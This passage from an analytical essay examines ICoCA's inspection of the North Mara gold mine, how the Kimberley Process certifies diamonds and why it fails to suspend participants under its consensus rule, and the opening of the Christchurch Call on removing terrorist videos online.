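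This finding is plausible for SGA's own guards, because they carry no guns and most of the recent allegations concern the police. Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) linked police at the mine to at least six killings between February and June 2024. Two months before ICoCA's visit, Coumans collected 28 reported cases from 2023 and 2024. They include people shot dead, tortured or maimed by tear-gas canisters, many of them bystanders on nearby roads or in the villages. She attributes these cases to the police, although one widow blamed "mine security" for shooting her husband.

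The Code requires guards to hand intruders to the authorities, but at North Mara the authorities are the police, who are accused of the killings. Whether SGA's contract conflicts with human rights under paragraph 20 therefore depends partly on what the police do when SGA calls them. ICoCA decided that question without investigating the police. It might have reached the same answer anyway, since paragraph 20 covers only a "direct" and "material" conflict and a company may have no one else to call, but its staff had not gathered the evidence needed to support its reasoning.

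ICoCA was also less cautious about the police than its remit would suggest. It described them as under-resourced, credited Barrick's community work with improving the situation, and saw "a strong likelihood" that security incidents would keep falling. One of its sources was the regional police commander. The summary reports that no private guard was injured in 2024 but gives no figure for villagers. ICoCA's list of the people it spoke to does not mention alleged victims, who may be hard to reach. Coumans withholds the names of everyone she interviews because of threats against villagers who speak out.

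Barrick, which hosted the visit, is an ICoCA observer, a status for clients and others who support the Code. ICoCA thanked the company for hosting in *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025), the notice that announced the public summary nine months after the visit. An inspector needs permission to enter a mine, so some dependence on the client is unavoidable. ICoCA gave the full report and its recommendations only to SGA and Barrick. Publishing the report would have let outsiders judge whether dependence on Barrick affected the findings. ICoCA promised a second visit to document what the two companies were doing.

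Other bodies have not settled the matter either. Tanzania's human rights commission looked into the mine in 2024. Barrick reported that the commission had found no human rights violations in relation to security, while Coumans quotes the commission as identifying deaths and injuries from clashes between young intruders and the police. Villagers told her that the mine's own grievance procedure no longer helps people whom the police have hurt. Barrick's subsidiaries settled two earlier lawsuits in England, in 2015 and 2024, brought by a total of 27 claimants. Kippenberg (2026), writing for Human Rights Watch in *Tanzania*, reported that a Canadian court dismissed another case because it had no jurisdiction. Barrick maintains that it does not control the police.

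In December 2022, two years before ICoCA's visit, some families sued a different certifier, the London bullion association (LBMA), which accepts gold from North Mara under its "responsible gold" standard. The relatives of two men who died at the mine in 2019, both aged 23, argue that the LBMA owed them a duty of care and that its careless certification let the abuses continue. Thirty more people joined in 2026, and their cases are on hold until the first two end, according to Leigh Day's *New allegations of killing and torture by security forces* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers. The LBMA replies that it does not accredit mines, has no staff in Tanzania and does not control the site. The High Court in London heard closing arguments on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to RAID's *‘Responsible gold’ on trial* (2026), a report by a British watchdog that has campaigned on the mine.

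Unlike the LBMA, ICoCA has sent people to the mine. It is not a defendant, and an English judgment would not bind the courts in Switzerland, where it is based. But if the families win, anyone who certifies a business in England will have to consider the people that business might injure, as well as the clients who rely on the certificate. This could affect Intertek, a certification body with its head office in London whose audits ICoCA accepts.

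## Certifying the product at the border: the Kimberley Process

ICoCA can check only the companies that join it, whereas the Kimberley Process reaches companies that never signed anything, because governments check the diamonds rather than the companies. A trader who wants to sell rough diamonds abroad needs a government certificate for them, and officials in the buyer's country must refuse diamonds that arrive without one.

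The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union and its members count as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026) puts their reported exports for 2025 at 264 million carats (about 53 tonnes), worth $25.3 billion. Mines produced 99 million carats that year, less than the export total because the same stone often crosses several borders before it is polished.

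### From embargo to certificate

In the 1990s rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. In 1998 the UN Security Council banned Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate, and the British campaign group Global Witness described the rebels' trade the same year. In 2000 a UN panel named people and governments that had helped the Angolan rebels evade the embargo. That May, southern African producers met in Kimberley, the South African mining town that gave the process its name.

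The Security Council extended the certificate requirement to Sierra Leone in July 2000. Sierra Leone's certificate included a section where officials in the importing country confirmed the certificate number and the shipment's weight and value. The US Secret Service examined the certificate for security flaws and was satisfied. It became the model for later certificates, according to MID Diamonds' trade blog post *Lack of uniformity of Kimberley Process certificates a result of history*.

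Rebels could evade an embargo on a single country by carrying stones over the border and selling them as the neighbour's. To prevent this, governments needed a scheme that covered all rough diamonds, whatever their origin. They adopted one at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003. The UN General Assembly had asked for an international scheme based mainly on national schemes, so each country designed its own certificate. *WDC newsletter 43*, published by the World Diamond Council, the industry's representative body, traces today's many certificate formats to that request.

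### One parcel from mine to factory

Suppose a mine in Angola sells 5,000 carats, worth $600,000, to an exporter who has a buyer in Antwerp. The rules in this example are real.

Angola should have *internal controls* that keep conflict diamonds out of its exports. The scheme's core document leaves most of the detail to recommendations, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2021) reproduces. Under these recommendations, governments should license every mine, small-scale digger and dealer, require dealers to record purchases and sales daily and keep the records for five years, and route cash purchases through banks. This stage is the hardest to police, because a digger can sell a stone to an unlicensed buyer in minutes. Other participants learn about a country's controls mainly from its annual report. By December 2026, the 60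 participants had submitted 54 reports for 2025, and a working group had completed six reports on review visits.

The exporter takes the stones to a government office, where officials seal them in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate. The certificate gives the stones' weight and value in dollars, the exporter, the importer and the expiry date. Because all the stones come from one country, Angola, it also names that country as their origin. The office should then e-mail the details to its counterpart in Belgium, which makes forgery harder. The Kimberley Process has warned that traders were offered fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of Congo.

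In Belgium the parcel must go to the Diamond Office in Antwerp. Under *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), officials there check that the seals are unbroken and that the certificate is valid and matches the shipment. EU authorities can open every container or choose which to open by risk. If the parcel passes, they confirm this within ten working days. If it fails, they detain it, but they can release it once the importer has corrected an honest mistake. They must report the failure to Angola and the European Commission within a month.

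Belgium also sends Angola a *confirmation of receipt*. It must include at least the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the names of the importer and exporter. It does not have to include the value, so an exporter who understated the price may go undetected.

The Antwerp dealer now mixes some of the Angolan stones with Canadian ones and sells them to a polishing factory in India. The new parcel needs an EU certificate, and the dealer must prove that the stones entered the EU lawfully. If the dealer belongs to a trade organisation that the Commission has approved, a signed declaration may be enough proof. Officials verify the contents, again checking either every parcel or only those selected by risk, and seal the container. Indian officials check the parcel on arrival. The scheme no longer applies to the stones once the factory has polished them.

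Participants must also neither import rough diamonds from non-participants nor export any to them. This *trade ban* gives the certificate its force. More than 90% of the world's diamonds go through Indian cutting and polishing works, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026), so a country outside the scheme has no lawful route to most of the factories that could use its stones. The Antwerp dealer never signed an international pledge, but could lose a $600,000 parcel under national law if it lacks a valid certificate. In Britain, for example, such stones can be seized, according to the UK Government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*.

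### Permission from the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally cannot refuse goods from one country that they accept from another, as JCK explained when the scheme began. The trade ban requires such refusals, so in May 2003 the WTO granted a waiver, a formal permission to depart from its rules. Governments might have argued that existing exceptions allowed the ban, but the waiver meant they did not have to test that argument in a dispute.

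The waiver is temporary and covers only WTO members that ask for it, which in 2011 were the EU and 19 others (European Commission, 2011). The WTO (2020) lists an extension to the end of 2024, and another request was up for decision at a meeting in December 2024 (Global Affairs Canada, *Statements of Canada*, 2024). WTO members probably granted it, because the EU still cited the waiver to justify its controls in a notice revised in February 2025 (WTO, *European Union #229 (v.4)*, 2024). If the waiver lapsed, a country shut out of the diamond trade could challenge the ban as discrimination.

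### The industry's own warranties

Governments check diamonds at borders, but a parcel may change hands several times inside one country. The industry covers these sales with its System of Warranties. Each seller states on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources and are conflict free. Unlike the government certificate, the warranty also covers polished stones and jewellery.

Companies keep the warranties they receive and issue, and compare the two once a year. If a dealer bought 3,000 carats under warranty and sold 3,400, the extra 400 should be explained, unless they came from older stock. The core document envisaged independent auditors verifying each company. The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties Guidelines* (2018), however, let a company use its own accountants and require external auditors only if national law does. The guidelines add that trade bodies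 "cannot be held responsible" for monitoring every company, though a member that breaks the rules risks expulsion.

The EU asks more of trade organisations whose members can export on a signed declaration. An independent auditor must certify each member's records, and the organisation must expel serious offenders and publicise the expulsion.

The World Diamond Council added a yearly online self-assessment in 2021, according to its *WDC marks UN's International Day of Peace* (2021). A company that completes it receives an identification number to put on its invoices, and registered trading partners can look up that number. Traders could accept the old warranty for rough stones until September 2024 and for other goods until September 2026. The number makes it easier to spot a seller who has ignored the system altogether, but it is mainly evidence that the company completed the self-assessment.

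The chain of warranties also depends on the first one being true. A seller can base a warranty on the supplier's written warranty, so honest dealers can pass a false warranty from the first sale all the way to a jeweller. Early take-up among retailers was hard to measure. When Global Witness (2007) asked companies in Britain about their policies, so few replied that it sent the questions again and extended the deadline by a month.

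### What mismatched statistics can reveal

Participants publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every half-year, partly so that others can spot anomalies. Suppose a country, Norvia, exports all the diamonds it mines to another, Sorland, and keeps no stocks. The table shows how different problems would change one year's figures.

| Invented case | Norvia mines | Norvia reports exporting | Sorland reports importing | Certificates issued / received |
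|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 1,000,000 carats | 1,000,000 carats, $100m | 1,000,000 carats, $100m | 200 / 200 |
| Smuggling with forged certificates | 1,000,000 carats | 1,000,000 carats, $100m | 1,120,000 carats, $112m | 200 / 224 |
| Smuggling into Norvia before export | 1,000,000 carats | 1,120,000 carats, $112m | 1,120,000 carats, $112m | 224 / 224 |
| Undervaluation | 1,000,000 carats | 1,000,000 carats, $70m | 1,000,000 carats, $100m | 200 / 200 |
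| Typing error | 1,000,000 carats | 1,000,000 carats, $100m | 1,090,000 carats, $100m | 200 / 200 |
| Shipments still on their way at New Year | 1,000,000 carats | 1,000,000 carats, $100m | 970,000 carats, $97m | 200 / 194 |

Forged certificates show up as the 24 that Sorland received but Norvia never issued. If smugglers bring foreign stones into Norvia and obtain genuine certificates there, the trade figures match, and only the gap between Norvia's mining and export figures reveals the smuggling. Stones smuggled out of Norvia without papers don't appear in any of these columns.

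Undervaluation falsifies the price of the diamonds without changing their recorded weight. If Norvia charges a 5% royalty on exports, the false price costs it $1.5 million. Sorland will notice only if its officials value the stones themselves. If they copy the $70 million from the certificates, both countries report the same wrong figure. Undervaluation is also hard to prove because, as Natural Resources Canada's *Diamond facts* points out, rough gem diamonds have no internationally set prices.

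The New Year gap should reverse in the next quarter's figures. In the fifth case, a clerk in Sorland typed 100,000 carats for a parcel of 10,000. The values and the number of certificates still match, and comparing the two countries' records certificate by certificate would expose the mistake. Officials can do this because EU authorities report the weight, value and origin on each certificate to the Commission every month, but outsiders usually see only totals.

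Total exports in 2025 exceeded total imports by about 471,000 carats, or 0.2%, while the reported value of imports was 1.3% higher than that of exports. Shipments in transit and the cost of freight and insurance could explain differences of this size. But the totals are weak evidence that the trade is clean, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Individual countries' figures are more worth questioning. The United Arab Emirates imported diamonds at an average of $78 a carat and exported them at $104, a third more. The EU, another trading centre, exported at slightly less than its average import price. Dealers in the Emirates may have added value by sorting stones or kept the cheaper ones, but the gap could also arise if the countries that sold to them undervalued the diamonds. Angola exported 12% more carats than it mined and reported no imports, as in the third invented case,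 but its miners may have sold stock from earlier years.

For some countries even this comparison is impossible. Guyana and Tanzania each reported production and exports of the same value, to the cent, according to the Kimberley Process's *Global Summary* and the country figures on its website. Officials there probably record production when diamonds are exported rather than when they are mined. If so, any foreign stones mixed in before export would count as local production.

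Prices per carat can help identify suspicious parcels. In 2025, Namibia's diamonds averaged $344 a carat and the Democratic Republic of Congo's averaged $5, so a large Congolese parcel priced like a Namibian one would merit investigation. A change in a country's average is harder to interpret. The Central African Republic's average fell from $203 in the first half of the year to $92 in the second, which could reflect smuggling, false prices or lower-quality stones.

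Corrections to the data can also be larger than any discrepancy smugglers are likely to cause, so the totals are of little use for detecting a few thousand smuggled carats. Diamond World's *Russia Retains Top Spot as World's Largest Diamond Producer in 2024* reported that Botswana mined 28.2 million carats that year, worth $3.3 billion. A year later, Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* (2026), also using Kimberley data, put Botswana's 2024 output at 18.1 million carats, worth $1.36 billion. The difference of ten million carats is more than the Democratic Republic of Congo's entire output in 2025. The value of Botswana's production in 2025 was 40% below the first figure for 2024 but 45% above the second.

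### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only rough diamonds, which the scheme defines as stones that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (roughly shaped). A polished diamond can cross any border without one. Smugglers who can get their stones to a willing cutter therefore need no forged papers, and the industry's warranty is the only remaining check before the stones reach a jeweller.

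The definition of a conflict diamond covers only rebel movements and their allies, so violence by a government does not count. Soldiers could kill villagers at a mine and its stones would still qualify for a certificate. The same applies to private guards working for the mine, as the Responsible Jewellery Council's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and WDC SoW* notes. Russia, which mined 32% of the world's diamonds by weight in 2025, can also certify its diamonds while it fights in Ukraine. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) says in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that the EU wants a broader definition that includes systematic violence by state actors, but participants have not agreed on one.

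The scheme also stops tracking origin when dealers mix stones from different countries. A certificate must name the country of mining only if all the stones in the parcel were mined in the same country. In the Antwerp example, the factory in India would know that the parcel came from the EU, but the certificate need not mention Angola or Canada. The Emirates and the EU issued 72% of all export certificates in 2025, and neither reported any mining. Not all of those parcels were mixed, but a buyer who wants to avoid one country's diamonds cannot rely on the certificate.

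In 2024 most participants and observers supported listing every country of origin on certificates for mixed parcels, according to the World Diamond Council's *Provenance transparency together with digitalization mark a significant step to future proof*. The four decisions at the December 2026 meeting concerned the secretariat's finances and who would chair the Process, and none dealt with this proposal. A list would help buyers avoid diamonds from certain countries, but it would not show which country each stone came from.

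### Certifying products or companies

An advantage of a product scheme is that companies can't avoid it by declining to join. A security company that dislikes ICoCA's rules can stay out and look for clients who don't care about membership, whereas a diamond exporter can avoid the Kimberley rules only by smuggling or leaving the trade. Product checks also cover companies that inspectors have never heard of, because an official has to handle every parcel.

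But a border official can check only the stones and their papers. A diamond looks the same whether the digger who found it earned a fair wage or worked at gunpoint. Likewise, a customs check on gold from the North Mara mine would not have revealed how guards treated intruders. Inspectors who certify companies can at least visit the site and talk to workers and villagers, although they may rely too heavily on the company that lets them in.

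Mistakes also spread further under the Kimberley Process than in schemes that certify companies. If a certifier passes a bad company, the damage is mostly limited to that company and its clients. But an exporting office that sells genuine certificates to smugglers can launder stones from a whole region, and every other participant will accept them, so weak controls in one country affect all the others.

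Border checks are cheap relative to the value of diamonds. The average export certificate in 2025 covered about $827,000 worth of stones. If checking a parcel costs $500, an invented but plausible figure, that is 0.06% of its value. The same check would add 10% to the price of a $5,000 load of timber. EU authorities may charge traders up to the cost of an inspection, so fees can cover this part of the system. Controls at thousands of small diggings cost much more, and poor producing countries must pay most of that cost.

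Product certification therefore suits goods that are valuable for their size, pass through a few official checkpoints and cause concern mainly because of where they come from. It works better when most buyers are in countries that enforce the ban. It does not suit guarding, where the harm happens during the work, or software, which anyone can copy and send abroad without going through customs.

The diamond industry has tried to add rules on conduct to a scheme built around origin. Since 2021, its revised warranty has also committed sellers to guidelines that support human rights, labour rights and measures against corruption. The main check on this commitment is the yearly questionnaire, which sellers complete themselves.

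## Suspending a participant when every state has a veto

The Kimberley Process can shut a country out of almost the entire legal diamond trade, but only if no participant, including the accused country, objects. Under the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, participants decide by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the chair "is to conduct consultations". A draft from August 2001 would have allowed majority votes. Ian Smillie, a former insider, recalls in *Paddles for Kimberley* that the negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure. The final text does not define consensus, and some participants came to treat it as unanimity.

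### How participants check one another

Each participant should file an annual report by 31 March. The Working Group on Monitoring, in which governments sit with industry and civil society observers, reads the reports with the trade statistics and summarises its findings for the annual plenary. At least once every five years, a team of about five people should spend up to a week in each country, visiting mines, customs posts and government offices. In *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, an explainer for the World Diamond Council, Benson describes these *review visits* as a way to improve controls as well as to expose breaches. If there are credible signs of a breach, the chair can send a special *review mission* on the Working Group's recommendation.

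The country under review has to agree to the mission, the team's size and its terms of reference. JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review* reports that when participants set up peer review in 2003, they reasoned that any country under suspicion would ask for a visit to clear its name. That reasoning holds for a government that cares about its reputation among diamond buyers and has little to hide.

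Visiting all 60 participants every five years requires twelve visits a year. The Process made five visits and one review mission in 2013, according to its report to the United Nations, and the monitoring group completed six visit reports in 2026. At six visits a year, each country would be visited once a decade. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents the campaign groups that observe the Process, said in its 2025 closing speech, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process*, that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit. It also complained that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises.

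Some early visits were also poor. Smillie describes a nine-member team that spent less than two hours outside Guinea's capital and took more than a year to write its report. In Ghana, a team missed conflict diamonds coming in from Côte d'Ivoire that United Nations investigators later found. Venezuela's government stage-managed its review and kept the team away from the mines.

Participants and observers can read the full reports, but the public usually cannot. Benson argues that confidentiality allows frank discussion. Smillie replies that insiders already know about most of the faults, and that publicity would put pressure on governments without harming the Process. Confidentiality may help persuade a government to invite a team, but once the report is written, it mainly protects that government from scrutiny by its own citizens.

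### The enforcement record

Smillie's account covers most of the cases up to 2010.

| Country | Problem | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine countries, 2003 | Failed a check of their laws and paperwork | Dropped from the list of participants | Brazil, Mexico and Norway later rejoined |
| Central African Republic, 2003 | Coup | Suspended | Reinstated after giving assurances and agreeing to a review |
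| Lebanon, 2004 | President had not signed the diamond law | Dropped | Readmitted in 2005 |
| Republic of Congo, 2004 | Exported more than it could account for | Dropped | Readmitted in 2007 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2005 | Rebels controlled diamond fields | Resolution against the trade; UN embargo | Stones leaked out through other countries; embargo ended in 2014 |
| Ghana, 2006 | Weak controls | Three months of outside supervision of exports | Remained a participant |
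| Venezuela, 2005–08 | Stopped issuing certificates but kept exporting | "Self-suspension" | Mining and smuggling continued |
| Zimbabwe, 2008–11 | Smuggling; soldiers killed miners | Work plan and a monitor | Never suspended; exports resumed |
| Central African Republic, 2013 | Rebels seized power | Suspended | Eased in stages and lifted in 2024 |

The Republic of Congo is the clearest success. In 2004 it seemed to be exporting far more diamonds than it mined or imported. Canada, then the chair, persuaded President Sassou-Nguesso in Brazzaville to accept a review. In May the review team surveyed the mining areas from the air and concluded that neither local mining nor official imports could explain the exports. The chair removed the country from the list in July, and one condition for its return was an independent survey of how many diamonds it could produce. Official diamond exports from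 the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo grew from $395 million in 2002 to $771 million in 2004. Smugglers may have lost a route through Brazzaville, but the expulsion can explain only part of that rise because it didn't happen until July 2004.

In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels held the diamond fields in the north, the situation the scheme was designed for. Participants passed a resolution against the trade in November 2005. A month later, the UN Security Council imposed an embargo that bound every country, including those outside the scheme. At their 2006 plenary, participants also took what *Killing Kimberley*, a campaigners' report, called a "tough stand" on Ghana. For three months, Ghana could export diamonds only under the supervision of outside experts. This was proportionate because it put Ghana's weak controls under oversight without cutting off honest miners.

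The same plenary agreed to send a mission to Venezuela, which had stopped issuing certificates in mid-2005, but the team did not arrive until October 2008. The following month, after a bitter debate about expulsion, Venezuela announced that it would suspend itself and halt production and trade for at least two years, and participants accepted the offer. Early in 2009 the Venezuelan authorities renewed the mineral leases of five diamond-mining cooperatives, and Smillie judged that not much had changed. Namibia, which was then the chair, praised the arrangement as an example of the "KP family" standing together.

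Zimbabwe's army killed miners and abused many others while suppressing a rush of unlicensed diggers at the Marange diamond fields. Stones from Zimbabwe also turned up in smuggling cases in Dubai and India in 2008. Kimberley Process participants argued for months before sending a review mission, which visited from 30 June to 4 July 2009. Smillie thought the mission's findings were clear but its recommendations vague. A joint work plan called for soldiers to leave the fields, and participants appointed a monitor whose terms of reference left out almost every disputed topic. In December 2009 Martin Rapaport, a prominent diamond dealer, complained that Marange stones had received Kimberley certificates and gone legally to the cutting centres. In 2011, participants meeting in Kinshasa agreed to allow exports from approved Marange mines. The monitoring group was still discussing that decision in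 2012, according to the Kimberley Process's *Working Groups* page.

The second suspension of the Central African Republic lasted eleven years in some form. Smugglers took its diamonds to neighbours such as Cameroon, where they could enter the legal trade, according to IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017). IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) reported that the embargo by then covered only parts of the country, and that participants had agreed to more flexible monitoring to encourage legal exports. The Civil Society Coalition now thinks that an embargo without strong supporting measures fuels smuggling and violence. The smuggling is well documented, but it is harder to establish whether the embargo also caused violence, because the country was at war anyway.

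### Why Zimbabwe stayed in

The killers at Marange were soldiers and not rebels, so the diamonds fell outside the narrow definition of a conflict diamond. This is the usual explanation for why Zimbabwe was not suspended, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Republic of Congo lost its place because it could not account for its exports, and nobody had to show that rebels had mined them. Zimbabwe's smuggling and weak controls could have justified suspension on similar grounds.

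Zimbabwe also had strong support from South Africa and other neighbours, any one of which could block a decision. Apparently no state was willing to do that for the Republic of Congo or Lebanon. When the Central African Republic was suspended in 2003 and 2013, the government that might have resisted had just fallen. Venezuela avoided a vote by consenting to its own punishment, which may be why the punishment was so mild.

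Timing probably mattered as well. In 2003 and 2004 participants were still checking who qualified to join, and could treat removal as a matter of incomplete paperwork. They preferred "dropped from the list" to "expelled". Removing a country that had been a participant for several years looked more like an accusation.

The veto can affect how the Process describes a dispute. Each year its chair drafts a resolution on conflict diamonds for the UN General Assembly. In 2009 Venezuela and Zimbabwe each insisted on removing any mention of themselves, and China insisted on removing references to human rights. The resolution passed without mentioning the disputes that had taken up most of the previous two years.

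### The argument over state violence

Participants agreed in 2012 that they urgently needed a broader definition of conflict diamonds (UK government, 2025). An earlier Canadian proposal would have covered violence by "public security forces" as well as private armed groups, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process must progress reform talks*. Attempts to agree on new wording failed in 2019 and again in the reform cycle that ended in 2025.

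The most promising text came from the African Diamond Producers Association in May 2025. It would have widened the definition of conflict diamonds to cover those used by other armed groups, by people and organisations under UN Security Council sanctions, and by their allies. It would also have covered threats to the well-being of diamond communities and the financing of any armed conflict, not just attempts to overthrow a government. The industry's description of the threats to communities included violence by mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies, but not by states.

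At the plenary in Dubai from 17 to 21 November 2025, Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom refused to support the change, according to the African association's statement, as reported in Jeffay's *Conflict Diamonds* (2025). The chair, from the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 countries had endorsed it, including every African country present, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025).

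The six wanted the definition to cover "state actors". African governments replied that this would threaten their sovereignty, and the World Diamond Council objected that treaties never use the term. The Council's objection is weak, since the drafters could have written "public security forces", as Canada had. The sovereignty objection is more serious, because a government that accepts the wider definition gives other governments grounds to ban its main export after a clash between its police and illegal miners. But villagers attacked by soldiers need protection as much as those attacked by a militia.

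Campaigners also refused to support the African text. Jaff Bamenjo, then coordinator of the Civil Society Coalition, said that leaving out governments would lower standards. He also said that "vetoes came from all sides", which suggests that a text covering state violence would have failed too. The Coalition's own phrase, "systematic or widespread violence", had come close to consensus. Opponents of the African text gave up protection that miners could have used against mercenaries and gangs. They may have feared that a compromise would settle the matter for another twenty years, a reasonable fear given how long this one took to negotiate.

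Participants met in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and tried again to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, told the opening session that they did not need "three more years of back and forth". They failed, and VanderLinden said the Council would ask Ghana to take up the question as chair in 2027, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

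The plenary did adopt a funding arrangement for the secretariat for 2027 to 2029, its budget for 2027, and rules for running the Process without a vice-chair. Participants also chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. Webindia123's *Kimberley Process adopts four key decisions to strengthen global diamond trade governance* (2026) reports that the outcomes appear in a statement by the chair. Jeffay's *KP Must Meet Minimum Expectations, says Civil Society* (2026) notes that participants had failed to agree on a joint communiqué at each of the previous three plenaries.

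Participants needed the rule on leadership because the Dubai plenary had ended without a chair for 2026. Israel had blocked Qatar, Zimbabwe had withdrawn its offer, and South Africa had objected to another year with the Emirates as chair. India eventually took the job. If participants struggle to appoint a chair by consensus, they will find it much harder to agree to punish a major producer.

### Russian diamonds

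Russia has been fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine, another participant, since February 2022, but its stones still qualify for Kimberley certificates. Even if the definition of conflict diamonds covered states, Russia could veto its own suspension. The African proposal would not have changed this, because it relied partly on Security Council sanctions, which Russia can also veto.

After the Process's Dubai plenary, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, complained that participants had been prevented from discussing how Russian diamonds finance the war. In New Delhi, participants still could not agree whether to acknowledge the concern, according to the Civil Society Coalition. Hans Merket, a researcher who belongs to the Coalition, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition while the scheme certified Russian stones as conflict-free. He thought the reform had been "a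 lost cause" from the start.

Both sides appealed to sovereignty. African governments invoked it to oppose outside judgement of their armies and police. At the UN General Assembly in April 2026, the EU insisted on respect for state sovereignty and condemned "the aggression of one Kimberley Process Participant against another" (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026).

Western governments acted outside the Process. In December 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies and the EU agreed to keep Russian diamonds out of their markets. They banned direct imports from January 2024, Russian stones of one carat or more polished in other countries from March, and those of half a carat or more from September. The EU also planned to require full records of each stone's journey, but postponed the start, first to March 2025 and then to January 2026.

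These bans require proof of origin that a Kimberley certificate can't provide, especially for polished stones and mixed parcels. Importers therefore need other evidence, and producers outside Russia have to bear some of the cost. The African producers accused the EU of trying to bypass the Process with its own rules, according to Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025). That fairly describes the bans, but the EU had no prospect of acting through the Process.

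EU sanctions also require unanimity among 27 governments, including Belgium, which has a diamond trade in Antwerp. They could agree to ban Russian diamonds because Russia has no vote in the EU. But the ban covers only EU markets, so buyers elsewhere can keep trading Russian stones. Russia was still the largest producer in 2025, so the bans have not stopped the mining, although they may have lowered the price Russia receives.

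### Would voting work better?

The Process has no legal authority over its participants, so Benson argues that the best way to keep them all cooperating is to have them agree in the first place. If a majority voted to suspend Russia, Indian customs officers would turn away Russian diamonds only if India's government told them to. If it refused, most of the world's cutting and polishing works would stay open to Russian stones. India would then be breaking the rules, and the majority would have to suspend it too or ignore the breach. If either country left, the certificate would cover much less of the trade.

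The risk that a participant will leave is a good reason for caution about suspending large producers and trading centres, but a much weaker defence of what happened over Zimbabwe or Venezuela. A small producer that leaves loses its lawful buyers, so the other participants have little to fear from its departure. The consensus rule still gives it the same veto as Russia.

Smillie proposed that participants first seek consensus and, if that failed, decide most matters by simple majority and suspensions by three-quarters of those present. The New Delhi meeting drew 51 participants, so a suspension there would have needed 39 votes, and any 13 participants could have blocked it. The African producers' association had 15 member countries in 2025, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Makes Headway in Expanding ‘Conflict Diamond’ Definition*. If all 15 had attended and voted together, they could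 have protected one of their own. The three-quarters rule would stop a country with only a few allies from blocking its own suspension, but it might not have been enough in Zimbabwe's case.

Under simple majority voting, the African definition would probably have passed in 2025, since 30 endorsements would be more than half of a meeting that size. The EU and the other five would then have had to change their laws to match a text they had rejected. If they had refused, customs officers in different countries would have applied different definitions to the same parcel.

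An independent panel could help establish the facts. Smillie wanted outside monitors to replace reviews by fellow governments, and the Ghana case supports him, because the UN's investigators found what the Kimberley team had missed. Outside experts would also have less reason than a friendly neighbouring government to write vague recommendations. But they would still need permission to enter a mine, and if their report went to a plenary that decided by consensus, the accused country could block any action on it.

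The World Trade Organization dealt with the veto by reversing the consensus rule for its trade disputes. A panel's ruling takes effect unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The Kimberley Process could apply the same idea to narrow, checkable breaches. If a panel found that a country was exporting far more diamonds than it could mine or import, the country would be suspended unless participants agreed to stop it. Such a rule could have allowed the suspension of the Republic of Congo without months of diplomacy. It would not apply to Russia, which can export its own production with valid certificates and accurate statistics. Participants would also have to adopt the rule by consensus, because the scheme's core document can be amended only that way.

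## Coordinating platforms after an attack: the Christchurch Call

Under the Christchurch Call, governments and internet companies work together to try to stop attackers' videos of killings from spreading. The Call has no certificate to withhold and no procedure for suspending anyone, so its supporters avoid the arguments over punishment that have stalled the Kimberley Process.

On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the first 17 minutes on Facebook. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021) reports that the video was online for nearly an hour before New Zealand's police alerted the company. Facebook's software had missed it, reportedly because the video contained "not enough gore". The stream had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook took it down, and some viewers had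 made copies. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies. Its software blocked 1.2 million during upload, and moderators had to remove the other 300,000.

Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a summit in Paris to launch the Call. The New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations* lists 17 governments that adopted it, eight of which were not at the meeting. The European Commission also adopted it, as did eight companies: Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube.

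### What each side promised

The text of the Christchurch Call sets out separate promises for governments and companies, followed by a joint list. All of them are voluntary.

Governments promised to address the causes of extremism, for instance through education, and to enforce existing laws against terrorist content. They also promised to encourage the media to report attacks without amplifying the attacker's material. They promised only to "consider appropriate action" on new regulation.

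The companies made more specific promises. They would take measures "seeking to prevent" the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, including its "immediate and permanent removal", and would act at once on the risks of livestreaming. They would publish their rules, let users appeal against removals, and report regularly on how much they removed. They also agreed to review whether their algorithms steered users towards such content and, if so, to make changes.

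Governments and companies jointly promised to develop a rapid response to attacks, help smaller platforms, support research and cooperate with police investigations, all while respecting human rights.

It is hard to tell when a company has broken these promises, because the Call does not define terrorist content or set a time limit for removing it. A company that tries to prevent uploads and fails has arguably still kept its promise.

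### From the alarm to the hash

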